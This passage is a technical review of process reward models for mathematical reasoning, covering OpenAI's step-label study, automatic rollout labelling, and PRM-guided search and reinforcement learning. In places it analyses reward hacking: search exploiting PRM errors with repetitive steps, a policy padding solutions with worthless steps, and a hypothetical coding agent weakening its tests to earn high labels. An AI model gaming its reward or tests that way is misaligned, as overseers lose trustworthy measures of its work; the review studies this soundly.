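Their argument is about what training rewards, but the study did not use rewards to train any generator. The PRM only picked among solutions that GPT-4 had written, so any tendency GPT-4 had to write bad reasoning was unchanged. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the post that announced the work, obscured this by saying that process supervision "directly trains the model" to produce reasoning that people endorse. That might happen if someone used the PRM in reinforcement learning. In July, Lightman said more precisely that the team had used the data only to train reward models and that using it to train better generators was an open question.

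Selection can still make a system safer for its users. If they see only the solution the PRM ranks highest, and the PRM detects bad reasoning, they will see less of it. The researchers could have measured this by having people check the chosen solutions line by line, as DeepMind did. Instead they graded only final answers, so a chosen solution with a trace error counted as a success if its final answer was correct.

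Some indirect evidence suggests that the PRM did judge reasoning. Small reward models improved when the large PRM, instead of the answer key, labeled whole solutions as correct or incorrect. As the researchers suggested, this is most likely because the PRM rejected solutions that reached the right answer by luck. The PRM also held up better than the ORM when there were more wrong solutions it could choose. This robustness matters for safety because a reward model used for oversight has to stay reliable as the search widens.

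The PRM still made mistakes, and the researchers published several. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice puts a ball from her bag into Bob's, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. GPT-4 counted five ways for this to happen, overlooking that Bob would have two balls of the matching colour to choose from, so it answered 1/6 instead of 1/3. The PRM accepted the step with the miscount.

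Later work shows that it is risky to infer sound reasoning from a higher score. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of checking solutions from several open-weight models by hand. In one test, a seven-billion-parameter PRM guided the search step by step on 100 of OpenAI's 500 held-out problems. Accuracy rose with more samples, but some of the right answers still rested on flawed reasoning, and the gap between the automatic and human grades persisted. The PRM was different from OpenAI's and smaller, and the checkers also failed solutions that skipped essential steps, which is a stricter standard than looking for false statements. Still, the study shows that a PRM can raise the measured score without solving the problem of right answers reached through flawed reasoning.

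OpenAI's experiments were even further from testing the danger that most worried alignment researchers. In the worst case that Lightman and colleagues describe, a model trained on outcomes learns to exploit its reward signal, but a frozen generator has no reward signal to exploit. Step labels would not remove the danger in training either, because a labeller's approval is also a proxy. A policy might learn to write flawed steps that the PRM rates highly, just as it might learn to reach wrong results that a program accepts. Step labels might well make this harder, since a flaw would have to escape a check of every step. That hypothesis is reasonable, but testing it would have required training a generator against each kind of reward model.

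### Was the tax negative?

The claim of a negative alignment tax holds for performance when choosing among GPT-4's solutions to mathematics problems. It holds under the measure Leike had proposed, which is how much extra computing power the safer system needs to catch up. The process reward model (PRM) was more accurate than the outcome reward model (ORM) for every number of samples, so it could match the ORM's accuracy with fewer. Both methods take much more computing power than asking GPT-4 once, but each sample takes the same amount with either method.

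Leike's other two taxes, on development and on time to release, were clearly positive. OpenAI had to recruit and screen specialists and run ten successive rounds of labelling. Lightman called the process "very expensive" and noted that human data costs about the same per label at any volume. Releasing PRM800K let other researchers use the labels for free, which lowered their development tax, at least on problems like those in MATH.

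Lightman and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how broadly their results would generalise beyond mathematics, and called for work in other fields. OpenAI also qualified its claim, saying the tax was negative "at least in the math domain". The chemistry and physics exams go slightly beyond that domain, but their problems also have definite answers.

*Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) later compared PRMs with ORMs and found mixed results. Its PRM consistently beat an ORM at picking among 64 solutions to MATH problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test, neither kind was reliably better. A nine-billion-parameter PRM beat the ORM on programming but did worse on science, while a 32-billion-parameter PRM did the opposite. These PRMs had step labels only for mathematics and learned from final results everywhere else. The experiment therefore suggests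 that skill at checking mathematical steps does not reliably transfer to other subjects, but it did not test how well a PRM would do with step labels for science or code.

The argument also assumes too close a link between performance and safety. Process supervision was called safer because people endorsed each step, but a developer who adopts PRMs for their accuracy may then find cheaper labels and end up scoring steps that no person has endorsed. In 2024 Luo and colleagues reported that a PRM trained on labels derived automatically from final answers did better than one trained on PRM800K. By 2026 the method in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* produced a step checker from labels on whole solutions alone.

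An alignment tax also depends on the alternative it is measured against. If someone finds a better way to train on outcomes, the tax on process supervision can go from negative to positive even though process supervision has not become any worse. OpenAI compared it with two kinds of outcome label, using one large and one small generator, and only for choosing among finished solutions. These comparisons show that the safer option doesn't have to reduce performance, but they are too narrow a basis for predicting what developers would choose a few years later.

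OpenAI met only half of Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard, because it measured capabilities carefully but supported its safety claim only with argument. The version of the paper that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, published in 2024 kept the claim of a negative alignment tax unchanged.

### The best case: a better judge is an oversight tool

A stronger defence of the claim does not require a safer generator. People who want to supervise capable AI systems need a way to tell good work from bad, particularly when the work is too long for them to check in full. A model that accurately finds the first wrong step in a long argument helps them do that. On this view, the PRM's accuracy is itself a safety result, because the research produces an evaluator and the MATH score measures how good that evaluator is.

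This defence fits the system described in "Let's Verify Step by Step", which states at the outset that a system trained or filtered by a reward model is only as reliable as that reward model. The PRM also gives an overseer more information than an ORM's single number, because it identifies a line that a person can then read. The small-scale experiment worked only because one trained model could replace hundreds of thousands of human decisions.

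Once trained, a PRM also doesn't need an answer key. A listener at Lightman's talk asked about proofs, which have no final answer for a program to compare. Lightman said that its use for proofs was one of the attractions of process supervision, because it checks each step. That brings the approach closer to the tasks Ought had in mind, where only the reasoning can be judged.

The most direct support came from Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, with funding from OpenAI's grants for research on supervising superhuman AI. They tested whether reward models trained on human labels for easy problems could also evaluate solutions to hard ones. MATH rates the difficulty of its problems from 1 to 5, so they trained reward models on the PRM800K labels for levels 1 to 3 and tested them on all levels. The reward models helped even on problems harder than any in their training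 data. Weighting votes by their scores beat simple majority voting, and the advantage was larger at levels 4 and 5 than on the easy problems. The best reward model was trained on both step labels and outcome labels.

Sun and colleagues then used a PRM to train the generator, which OpenAI had not done. The table gives the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model on OpenAI's 500 held-out problems when it writes one solution to each.

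| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|--|--|--|--|
| Imitating easy solutions | 28.2 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy problems, rewarding right answers | 42.0 | 14.1 | 27.4 |
| Then reinforcement learning on all problems, with PRM scores and the answers to easy ones | 45.4 | 14.9 | 29.4 |

Rewards from the PRM helped, but most of the improvement came without them. On the hard problems, the model trained with PRM rewards scored only 0.8 percentage points higher than the one rewarded for right answers, a difference of about two problems. It was also trained on hard questions that the other model was not, so even that gain may not be due to the step scores alone. The evidence for using PRMs to judge existing work is therefore considerably better than the evidence for using them to train models, and the oversight argument depends only on the first use.

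This approach needs a judge that is reliable on problems people cannot judge well themselves, but level 5 of MATH is well within the reach of human experts. Sun and colleagues could measure success only because the hard problems had known answers. Labels are also hard to obtain. OpenAI had already needed PhD students for high-school competition problems, and Lightman expected that supervising solutions at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad would require rarer skills and cost more. His team was looking for ways to get more from each label, and he was trying synthetic data, though he said that nobody yet had conclusive results on using a large model to improve itself in mathematics.

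## December 2023 to mid-2024: step labels without human labellers

In May 2023 Lightman and colleagues relied on human labellers because there was "no simple way to automate process supervision". Seven months later, Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023) presented one in *MATH-SHEPHERD*. They labelled the steps of about 440,000 solutions by having a language model finish each partial solution several times and counting how often it got the right answer. The team, which included researchers from Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, trained its reward models without any human step labels. This let groups that could not pay specialists use process supervision. It also changed what a step label means, because a step now earned a good label by leading to the right answer, whether or not a person would accept it.

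### How rollouts replace a labeller

The method needs a problem with a known answer, a solution to label, and a language model to act as the "completer". To label step t, the completer reads the problem and the first t steps and writes N different endings, called rollouts. A program then compares each rollout's final answer with the answer key. If Kₜ of the N rollouts are right, the soft version of the label is

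cₜ = Kₜ / N.

The hard label is 1 if at least one rollout is correct and 0 if none are. With three correct rollouts out of eight, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

The idea comes from Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to judge a position by playing out many continuations. Peiyi Wang and colleagues defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", because they argued that the purpose of reasoning is to reach a well-founded result. They trained on hard labels mainly for convenience, since a reward model can then learn to predict one of two tokens. Soft labels made no substantial difference to the reward model's performance.

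The researchers checked the automatic labels against 160 steps from GSM8K's training problems that they had labelled by hand. Hard labels agreed with the human labels 86% of the time when a 70-billion-parameter completer generated four rollouts per step. Older automatic methods, which matched steps against a reference solution, reached about 76% at best.

Sampling more than four rollouts made the hard labels less accurate. If the completer recovers from a wrong step one time in ten, the chance that at least one of N rollouts succeeds is 1 − 0.9ᴺ, which is 34% for four rollouts, 57% for eight and 97% for 32. With enough rollouts, almost any mistake that the completer can repair gets the label "correct". Soft labels don't have this problem and moved closer to the human labels as N grew, but they are imprecise with few rollouts, as *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out.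 If the true chance of success from a step is 50%, eight rollouts will give a label of 0.25 or lower, or 0.75 or higher, more than a quarter of the time.

The 86% figure is encouraging, but it was measured under favourable conditions. The sample was small and came from grade-school problems, while more than half of the training solutions were for MATH. The training labels also came from a much smaller completer, with seven billion parameters, using eight rollouts per step, and no human check covered that combination.

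### Better reranking from the same answer key

Peiyi Wang and colleagues tested the resulting reward model, Math-Shepherd, by using it to select one of 256 solutions to each problem. Each solution received the score of its lowest-scoring step. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The MATH problems are the 500 that OpenAI had held out.

| Generator | GSM8K: voting | GSM8K: ORM | GSM8K: Math-Shepherd | MATH: voting | MATH: ORM | MATH: Math-Shepherd |
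|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| LLaMA2-70B | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 |
| LLemma-34B | 82.6 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 88.2 | 92.6 | 93.3 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 |

Math-Shepherd did best in every comparison, usually by a small margin. It beat the ORM by about one point on GSM8K and by 1.7 to 4.1 points on MATH. Weighting votes by its scores raised the MATH results a little further, to 48.1% for DeepSeek-67B. Using it as a reward in reinforcement learning also improved accuracy.

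The ORM and Math-Shepherd learned from the same solutions and the same answer key. Math-Shepherd's only additional information came from the completer's eight attempts to finish the solution from each step, so it was extra computation that improved the reward model.

The reward model's size also affected the results. Reward models with 70 billion parameters kept improving as the number of candidate solutions grew, while those with 7 billion got worse. Using a small reward model to judge a large generator's solutions gave worse results than plain voting.

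On MATH, Peiyi Wang and colleagues also found that their labels trained a better reward model than PRM800K did. They explained that their dataset was four times as large and that PRM800K contains solutions by GPT-4, which differ from those of the open-weight models in the test. Neither explanation depends on rollouts judging steps better than people do. They left open the effect of noise in their own labels.

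Zihan Wang, Yunxuan Li and colleagues (2024), at Google and the University of California, San Diego, had the same idea independently. They called it model-induced process supervision (MiPS) in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, and trained their reward model on soft labels. Compared with an ORM, it raised accuracy by 0.67 points on GSM8K, 4.16 on MATH and 0.92 on MBPP, a set of beginner Python problems in which they treated each line of code as a step. They generated extra solutions to train the ORM because MiPS produces several labels per solution. On MATH, though, both reward models did worse than majority voting, probably because they were smaller than the generator.

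With human labels, it makes sense to combine step scores by taking their product or minimum, since one bad step spoils a solution. For MiPS, both rules did worse than the ORM, and taking the *maximum* worked much better. Zihan Wang and colleagues explained that an imperfect completer often fails even from a sound step, so a low soft label is weak evidence of a mistake, while a high one shows that the completer can reach the answer from that step. Early steps tended to get low, noisy scores, so the maximum depended mostly on the later ones. Hard labels tend to overrate steps instead, and they worked better with the minimum. Because the maximum ignores every step but the highest-scoring one, its success with soft labels suggests that the scores were not measuring whether each step was correct.

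### OmegaPRM searches for the first error

Testing every step takes a lot of compute. In June 2024 Luo and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that included two of the researchers behind MiPS, introduced OmegaPRM, a method that needs less. They started from OpenAI's observation that a PRM needs labels only up to the first mistake. If no rollout from the middle of a failed solution succeeds, the first mistake is probably in the first half, and if any does, the mistake should be in the second. Repeating the test on that half soon narrows the search to one step.

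In this example, a 16-step solution makes its first mistake in step 11 and reaches a wrong final answer. Each test uses eight rollouts, and the success counts below are invented.

| Test | Rollouts start after | Successes | First mistake must be in |
|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | Step 8 | 3 of 8 | Steps 9–16 |
| 2 | Step 12 | 0 of 8 | Steps 9–12 |
| 3 | Step 10 | 2 of 8 | Steps 11–12 |
| 4 | Step 11 | 0 of 8 | Step 11 |

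Labelling every step would take 16 × 8 = 128 rollouts, or 120 without the last step, whose answer is already known. Binary search takes 4 × 8 = 32. In general, for M steps and k rollouts per test, binary search reduces the number of rollouts from about kM to k log₂ M, so it saves more rollouts on longer solutions.

Binary search makes this saving by testing four points and inferring the rest, which is valid only if some rollout succeeds from every point before the first mistake and none succeeds afterwards. If the first mistake were in step 6 but a rollout from step 8 recovered from it, the search would move to the second half and never test step 6. Luo and colleagues tried to limit such errors by having the model attempt each problem 32 times and discarding the problems it always or never solved. The model can recover from almost any mistake on a very easy problem, and it fails even from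 a good start on a very hard one.

OmegaPRM also keeps its rollouts. Each problem grows into a tree, in which every node is a partial solution and its branches are different ways to continue. A rollout from one search can then become the solution that the next search examines. To choose among the stored rollouts, the algorithm uses a score,

Q = α^(1 − c) · β^(length / L),

where c is the soft label at the point where the rollout began, and the researchers set α to 0.5, β to 0.9 and L to 500 tokens. The first factor is 0.92 for a rollout that began where seven of eight attempts succeed, but 0.55 where only one does. The second factor penalises length, and a separate term favours parts of the tree that the algorithm has rarely visited. The aim is to find wrong answers that began well, since these contain mistakes the model should have avoided. OpenAI had shown its labellers "convincing" wrong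 answers for much the same reason.

Luo and colleagues report that OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels with the same amount of computation that produced 200,000 by testing every step, a 75-fold difference. Binary search alone accounts for a factor of about four on a 16-step solution, so most of the difference presumably comes from reusing rollouts. They trained on a random 1.5 million of the labels, a tenth of the total, covering OpenAI's 12,000 training problems.

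They then used the PRM to weight the votes of 64 solutions per problem. These are the percentages of the 500 held-out MATH problems that each generator solved:

| Source of step labels | Gemini Pro | Gemma 2 27B |
|--|--|--|
| None (majority voting) | 67.2 | 54.7 |
| Math-Shepherd | 67.2 | 57.4 |
| PRM800K | 67.6 | 57.2 |
| OmegaPRM | 69.4 | 58.2 |

In the main result, Gemini Pro rose from 51% to 69.4%. Voting alone accounts for 16.2 points of the gain, and the PRM for the other 2.2, or 11 problems. Gemma 2 rose from 42.3% to 58.2%, with 3.5 points due to the PRM. OmegaPRM led PRM800K by nine problems with Gemini and five with Gemma. The comparison shows that developers no longer needed human labels to get this much benefit from a PRM. It doesn't show that automatic labels are more accurate than human ones because, as with Math-Shepherd, the labelled solutions differed as well as the kind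 of label.

### When a wrong step gets a good label

The solution to 3(x − 4) + 2 = 11 in which two mistakes cancel shows what rollouts can miss. Suppose the completer writes eight rollouts from each of the first three steps:

| Step | Correct? | Right answers | Soft label | Hard label |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 1. 3x − 12 + 2 = 11 | Yes | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. 3x − 14 = 11 | No | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 3. 3x = 21 | No | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |

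From step 2, seven rollouts continue with the bad equation and reach x = 25/3. The eighth recomputes −12 + 2 in the earlier line as −10 and gets x = 7. That one rollout is enough to make step 2's hard label "correct". Step 3 is also wrong, but continuing from 3x = 21 gives x = 7, so even its soft label is perfect.

The reward model inherits these errors. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. One solution correctly finds the factors 3, 7 and 481, then treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. A PRM trained on rollout labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100. After the researchers removed the credit for rollouts that explicitly corrected an earlier step, a newly trained PRM gave it 42.6.

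Sound steps can also get bad labels, because the completer may fail later for unrelated reasons. In another example, the first PRM gave a correct conversion from base 3 a score of only 40.3.

Xie and colleagues tested seven completers and found that their hard labels matched the human labels in PRM800K only 61% to 67% of the time. Math-Shepherd's 86% came from easier problems, and newer models may be better at recovering from mistakes. The larger general-purpose completers, with up to 32 billion parameters, matched the human labels slightly less often than small models specialised in mathematics. In 2023, however, Peiyi Wang and colleagues had found that larger completers made better labels. Greater ability apparently improves the labels until the completer starts correcting the mistakes it is supposed to expose.

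### What the label estimates

In reinforcement learning, a "value" is the expected reward for a policy from its current position onward. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the value of a partial solution is the chance of finishing it correctly. The soft label estimates this chance, which depends on the completer. The same step can have a value of 0.2 for one completer and 0.9 for another, even though its correctness doesn't change. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) write in *SCAN* that a PRM trained this way estimates only the completer's potential to reach the answer.

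A month before Math-Shepherd, Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, had proved that ordinary outcome supervision leads to the same quantity. Their model learns from whole solutions, with the final answer's label copied onto every step. Suppose that n training solutions begin with the same partial solution and k of them end correctly. The model must give that beginning a single score v, and its total squared error is

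k(1 − v)² + (n − k)v².

The error is smallest when v = k/n, the share of solutions with this beginning that end correctly. This is the soft label, with the n solutions as rollouts. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training PRMs, is also smallest there.

An outcome-supervised model's score for a partial solution and a PRM's score from soft rollout labels estimate the same quantity in different ways. Long partial solutions rarely occur twice in a training set, so Yu and colleagues' model has to generalise from similar ones, while Math-Shepherd and MiPS sample new endings for each. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) treats the two as alternative ways to estimate a value, and describes the outcome-supervised approach as more data-efficient but less accurate. OpenAI's ORM learned from the same kind of label as Yu and colleagues' model, but the researchers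 used only its score at the end of the solution.

Hard labels add a threshold, so they record whether the completer finishes correctly in at least one of N attempts. Both kinds of label are based only on the outcomes of attempts that continue from the step.

Value and correctness can differ greatly. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 1, 1, 4 and 6, the step 1 + 1 = 2 is correct, but its value is zero because it leaves 2, 4 and 6, which can't make 24. Yu and colleagues compared labels for whether steps were correct with labels for whether they were also helpful. The labels agreed 98.6% of the time on GSM8K but only 56.9% of the time on the Game of 24. They then used a PRM trained only on correctness and an outcome-trained model to guide a search. The two models did about equally well on GSM8K, but only the outcome-trained model succeeded on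 the Game of 24.

Yu and colleagues saw this as a reason to prefer values, because search depends on estimating where a step leads. They are right about search, but this also gives a developer who wants more right answers a good reason to stop checking whether each step is correct. The change is easy to miss because, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes, researchers use the name "process reward model" for both kinds of model.

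### Which safety advantages survive

In 2023, OpenAI had claimed that one advantage of process supervision was reasoning "endorsed by humans". Rollout labels lose this advantage because people supply the problems and answers but nobody reads the steps. Ought (2022) had described a system halfway between process-based and outcome-based, in which a black-box predictor of results chooses among actions that people have judged good in advance. Selection with Math-Shepherd is closer to an outcome-based system because nobody screens the candidates first.

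Rollout labels also bring back outcomes as a proxy for good behaviour, which process supervision was meant to avoid. Suppose a programming agent can edit the tests that decide whether its work succeeds. If it weakens the tests, nearly every rollout from that step passes, so the step gets an excellent label. Final-answer supervision would reward the same cheating, but step labels would also mark weakening the tests as one of the best moves. The danger is remote in MATH, where a model cannot alter the answer key, but it would matter if developers applied the same method to agents.

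Automatic labels weaken the argument that process supervision makes reasoning more readable, but they don't eliminate it. A completer trained on ordinary mathematical writing will probably do better from a clear step than from a garbled one, but the label reflects what the completer can use, and a person may need something else. OmegaPRM doesn't even require a step to be a complete thought. Luo and colleagues cut solutions into about 16 pieces of similar length and treated any run of consecutive tokens as a valid step, so a step could be half a sentence, which a person could hardly endorse.

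Rollout labels still allow more precise feedback, because a score for each step helps to locate errors, whatever the score was trained to predict. In mathematics, a mistake usually lowers the chance of a right answer, so a sudden fall in the scores is a useful warning. Peiyi Wang and colleagues give an example from a Hungarian school exam, in which a solution added six terms of a sequence and wrote 90 + 15d where the constant should have been 108. Math-Shepherd's score dropped from 0.99 to 0.53 at that line and stayed low afterwards. The outcome reward model gave the whole solution 0.84, which was higher than its score for a solution with the right answer.

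Ding and colleagues tested the reply more systematically by comparing rollout labels with human marks for the first error. On problems that the completer usually solved, and where it detected an error, the labels generally placed the error near the right step, which is still much more useful to a person checking a long solution than no location. But they often missed the exact step and tended to place the error too late, because the completer would repair the first mistake and fail only after others had accumulated.

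A high score is less useful to that person, because it may mean either that the step is sound or that the completer can recover from an error in it. This ambiguity could grow as models improve, because a completer, unlike a human judge, may miss more mistakes as it gets better at mathematics. Ding and colleagues examined two completers in detail and found that the stronger one's late error locations were concentrated on the problems it was most confident of solving.

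Rollout labels also require an answer key, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, so the method can't be used on the open-ended tasks that Ought had in mind unless someone adapts it. A PRM trained on rollouts can still score a new argument, but any skill it has at this must carry over from problems with known answers.

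## 2024: step scores in search and reinforcement learning

Rollouts made step labels cheap enough for many groups to train a PRM. In 2024, besides ranking finished solutions, researchers used PRM scores to guide search as a generator wrote and to reward the generator during training. Search improved accuracy substantially, though stronger search also exploited more of the PRM's mistakes. Training had mixed results, and one policy learned to fill its solutions with worthless steps because every step earned some reward.

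### Steering a solution step by step

Best-of-N applies the PRM only after the generator has finished, so the scores come too late to help if all N solutions go wrong early. Beam search applies the PRM during generation. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) start with N candidate first steps and keep the N/M that the PRM scores highest. The generator then writes M next steps for each one kept, which brings the number of candidates back to N, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete.

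The example below uses invented scores, with N = 4 and M = 2. The problem is to count the positive whole numbers below 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5, and the answer is 46.

| Round | Continues from | Candidate step | Score | Kept? |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | Start | A: There are 33 multiples of 3 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 1 | Start | B: There are 20 multiples of 5 | 0.30 | No |
| 1 | Start | C: List the numbers: 3, 5, 6, 9, 10 … | 0.55 | No |
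| 1 | Start | D: Add the multiples of 3 and 5, then subtract those of 15 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 2 | A | There are 19 multiples of 5, so the answer is 52 | 0.15 | No |
| 2 | A | There are 19 multiples of 5 and 6 of 15 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 2 | D | 33 + 19 − 6 = 46 | 0.95 | Yes |
| 2 | D | 33 + 20 − 6 = 47 | 0.40 | No |

After two rounds, both surviving solutions are on track to reach 46, while best-of-4 would have used half its computation to finish B and C. But step C is correct, and it scores poorly because a PRM trained on rollouts predicts how likely the generator is to succeed, and a generator that lists 46 numbers will probably make a mistake. Beam search has permanently discarded that approach, and it would do the same to any correct beginning that the PRM scored too low.

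Lookahead search is meant to make the scores more accurate. The generator continues from each step for up to k further steps, and the PRM's score at the end of that continuation is used as the original step's score. This takes about k + 1 times as much computation.

Monte Carlo tree search can return to a neglected branch. It stores partial solutions in a tree and repeats a cycle: follow a promising path, add new steps, continue to an answer, and pass the result back to every step on the path. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, choose the path with a standard rule,

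UCT(s) = Q(s) + c √(ln N_parent / N(s)),

where Q(s) is the average result from step s, N(s) is the number of visits to it, N_parent is the number of visits to the step before it, and c is 2. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as −1. Suppose the search has visited one step nine times, with six right answers, and its rival once, with a wrong answer. The first has an average of 0.33 and a UCT score of 1.34. The second has an average of −1 but a UCT score of 2.03, so the search gives it another try.

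### Which search won

Snell and colleagues compared these methods, except for full tree search, on OpenAI's 500 held-out MATH problems, using a Google PaLM 2 model as the generator. They first trained a PRM on PRM800K, but even best-of-N easily exploited its errors. They suspected that the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K differed too much from PaLM 2's, so they switched to rollout labels, as in Math-Shepherd. They also sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the generator solved them in 2,048 attempts.

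With a small budget of solutions per problem, beam search clearly beat best-of-N. As the budget grew towards 256, its lead shrank and it often fell behind, mostly because of the easy problems. On the two easiest difficulty groups, beam search got worse with more computation, while best-of-N did not. Beam search won consistently on the third and fourth groups, and no method made much progress on the hardest. Lookahead search generally did worst for the same budget.

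The likely explanation is that search exploited the PRM. Snell and colleagues found high-scoring solutions that ended in repetitive, uninformative steps, and others that were only one or two steps long. On easy problems the PRM is mostly right, so pushing its score higher mainly amplifies irrelevant features that raise the score. On harder problems the generator seldom finds the answer unaided, so the PRM's guidance helps more than its errors hurt. OpenAI's PRM had stayed reliable across 1,860 finished solutions, but beam search is a harsher test because it selects on the score at every step.

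Picking the best method for each difficulty level nearly beat best-of-N with a quarter of the computation, 16 solutions instead of 64. That figure excludes the 2,048 samples needed to estimate each problem's difficulty. The researchers also compared the small model with one about 14 times larger, using the same total computation for each. Extra search could help more than a larger model on easy and medium problems, but the larger model helped more on the hardest ones.

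*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best method also depends on the generator and the PRM. It reported that a one-billion-parameter model with well-chosen search beat a 405-billion-parameter one on the same 500 problems. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested eight open models and found that no strategy was always best.

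### rStar-Math: search that produces its own training data

The fullest pipeline for small models came from Microsoft Research Asia in January 2025. Guan and colleagues used tree search both to answer problems and to generate training data for two seven-billion-parameter models. One was the generator. The other was a process preference model (PPM), a PRM that learns from comparisons between steps. Each round worked as follows:

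1. Tree search builds solutions to 747,000 problems with known answers. The generator writes every step as a short explanation with Python code, and a program discards any step whose code fails to run.
2. Each step gets a value based on how often the solutions passing through it reach the right answer.
3. For each problem, the two correct solutions with the highest average step values become training examples for the next generator.
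4. At each step, the two highest-valued continuations that led to right answers are paired with the two lowest-valued ones that led to wrong answers. The next PPM learns from these pairs.

The PPM's training loss for a pair is −log σ(r_good − r_bad), where r is the PPM's score and σ converts the difference into a probability. The loss falls as the better step's score rises above the other's. Guan and colleagues thought the values were too noisy to serve as exact targets but reliable enough to distinguish good steps from bad ones.

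The label "step-by-step verified" overstates how thoroughly the resulting solutions were checked. Running the code catches steps that crash, but not steps whose code runs and computes the wrong quantity. The rest of the verification relies only on final answers, and no person or program checks whether the explanation is sound.

The first round needed a 236-billion-parameter model to produce the data and took about two weeks on 80 high-end processors. The small models produced the data in later rounds. Over four rounds, the share of training problems with at least one correct solution rose from 60% to 90%. The researchers then inspected 20 of the unsolved problems and found that the answer key was wrong for 19 of them.

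The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH and on the 2024 AIME, a harder American competition with 30 problems. In the rows with a reward model, its scores are used to choose among eight solutions per problem on MATH and 16 on AIME.

| System | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|--|--|--|
| Original seven-billion-parameter model | 58.8 | 0.0 |
| Final generator, one attempt | 78.4 | 26.7 |
| With ORM and best-of-N | 82.6 | 26.7 |
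| With PRM trained on step values, and tree search | 88.2 | 46.7 |
| With PPM and tree search | 89.4 | 50.0 |
| OpenAI's o1-mini | 90.0 | 56.7 |

Training the generator added 19.6 points on MATH, and the process preference model (PPM) with tree search added another 11. With 64 solutions, the scores rose only slightly, to 90.0 on MATH and 53.3 on AIME.

The ORM comparison changes both the reward model and the search, so it can't isolate the effect of the step scores. The methods also used different amounts of computation. Tree search generated 32 candidates for each step, and each finished MATH solution took 5,453 tokens on average. Learning from pairs of steps and learning from the values directly gave results that differed by only 1.2 points on MATH, or about six problems, and by one problem on AIME.

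Two other tests better separate the effects of the reward model and the training data. When the researchers kept the first round's generator and replaced only the PPM with those from later rounds, accuracy on MATH rose from 75.2% to 87.0%. Step values also helped to choose training examples. The original model reached 78.4% when trained on solutions selected by step values, compared with 73.4% for solutions selected by an ORM and 72.4% for correct solutions picked at random.

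These scores are now out of date. In 2025 an experimental OpenAI reasoning model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result that *Population-Evolve* (2025) cites. In the same month that rStar-Math came out, DeepSeek explained why it had given up on PRMs for its reasoning model, R1.

### Rewarding steps during training

Search must be repeated for every new problem, whereas reinforcement learning is meant to build the improvement into the generator. The usual algorithm at the time, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses a second network, the value model, to predict the reward. It then makes text more likely if it scored higher than predicted and less likely if it scored lower. It also limits the size of each update and penalises the generator for drifting far from the original model.

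With an ORM, the policy gets its reward at the end of the solution. Peiyi Wang and colleagues instead used Math-Shepherd to reward the policy after each step. For Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, PPO with an ORM raised accuracy from 77.9% to 81.8% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 31.3% on MATH. PPO with step rewards reached 84.1% and 33.0%. For a second model, LLaMA2-7B, step rewards beat the ORM by 2.4 points on GSM8K and 0.8 on MATH. Selection improved Mistral's MATH accuracy more than training did. When Math-Shepherd picked from 256 solutions by the trained model, accuracy rose from 33.0% to 43.5%.

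In February 2024 DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO saves memory by doing without the value model. It samples a group of solutions to the same problem, 64 in DeepSeek's main training run, and uses their average reward as the standard of comparison. In the outcome version, every token in solution i gets the same credit,

(rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

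where rᵢ is the solution's reward. The process version applies this formula to the scores of all the steps in the group. It then credits each token with the sum of the adjusted scores from its own step to the end.

This example calculation uses invented PRM scores for a group of two solutions. The six scores have a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.30.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|--|--|--|--|
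| Solution A, PRM score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Solution A, credit | +2.01 | +1.23 | +0.78 |
| Solution B, PRM score | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Solution B, credit | −2.01 | −2.80 | −1.57 |

Both solutions open with a step that scores 0.9, yet training makes B's opening less likely because of what came after it.

DeepSeek tested both versions on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and the process version did better on GSM8K and MATH. The company was cautious about why reinforcement learning worked. In a larger model, it made correct answers more common among the samples but did not increase the number of problems the model solved at least once in K attempts. DeepSeek also warned against trusting step labels too far, citing an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong, and called for algorithms that tolerate unreliable rewards.

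### Paying for progress

In October 2024, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues at Google and Carnegie Mellon University reported in *Rewarding Progress* that automatically trained PRMs had improved on ORMs by only 1–2%. They argued that researchers had been rewarding the wrong quantity, and proposed rewarding a step for how much it *changes* the chance of success.

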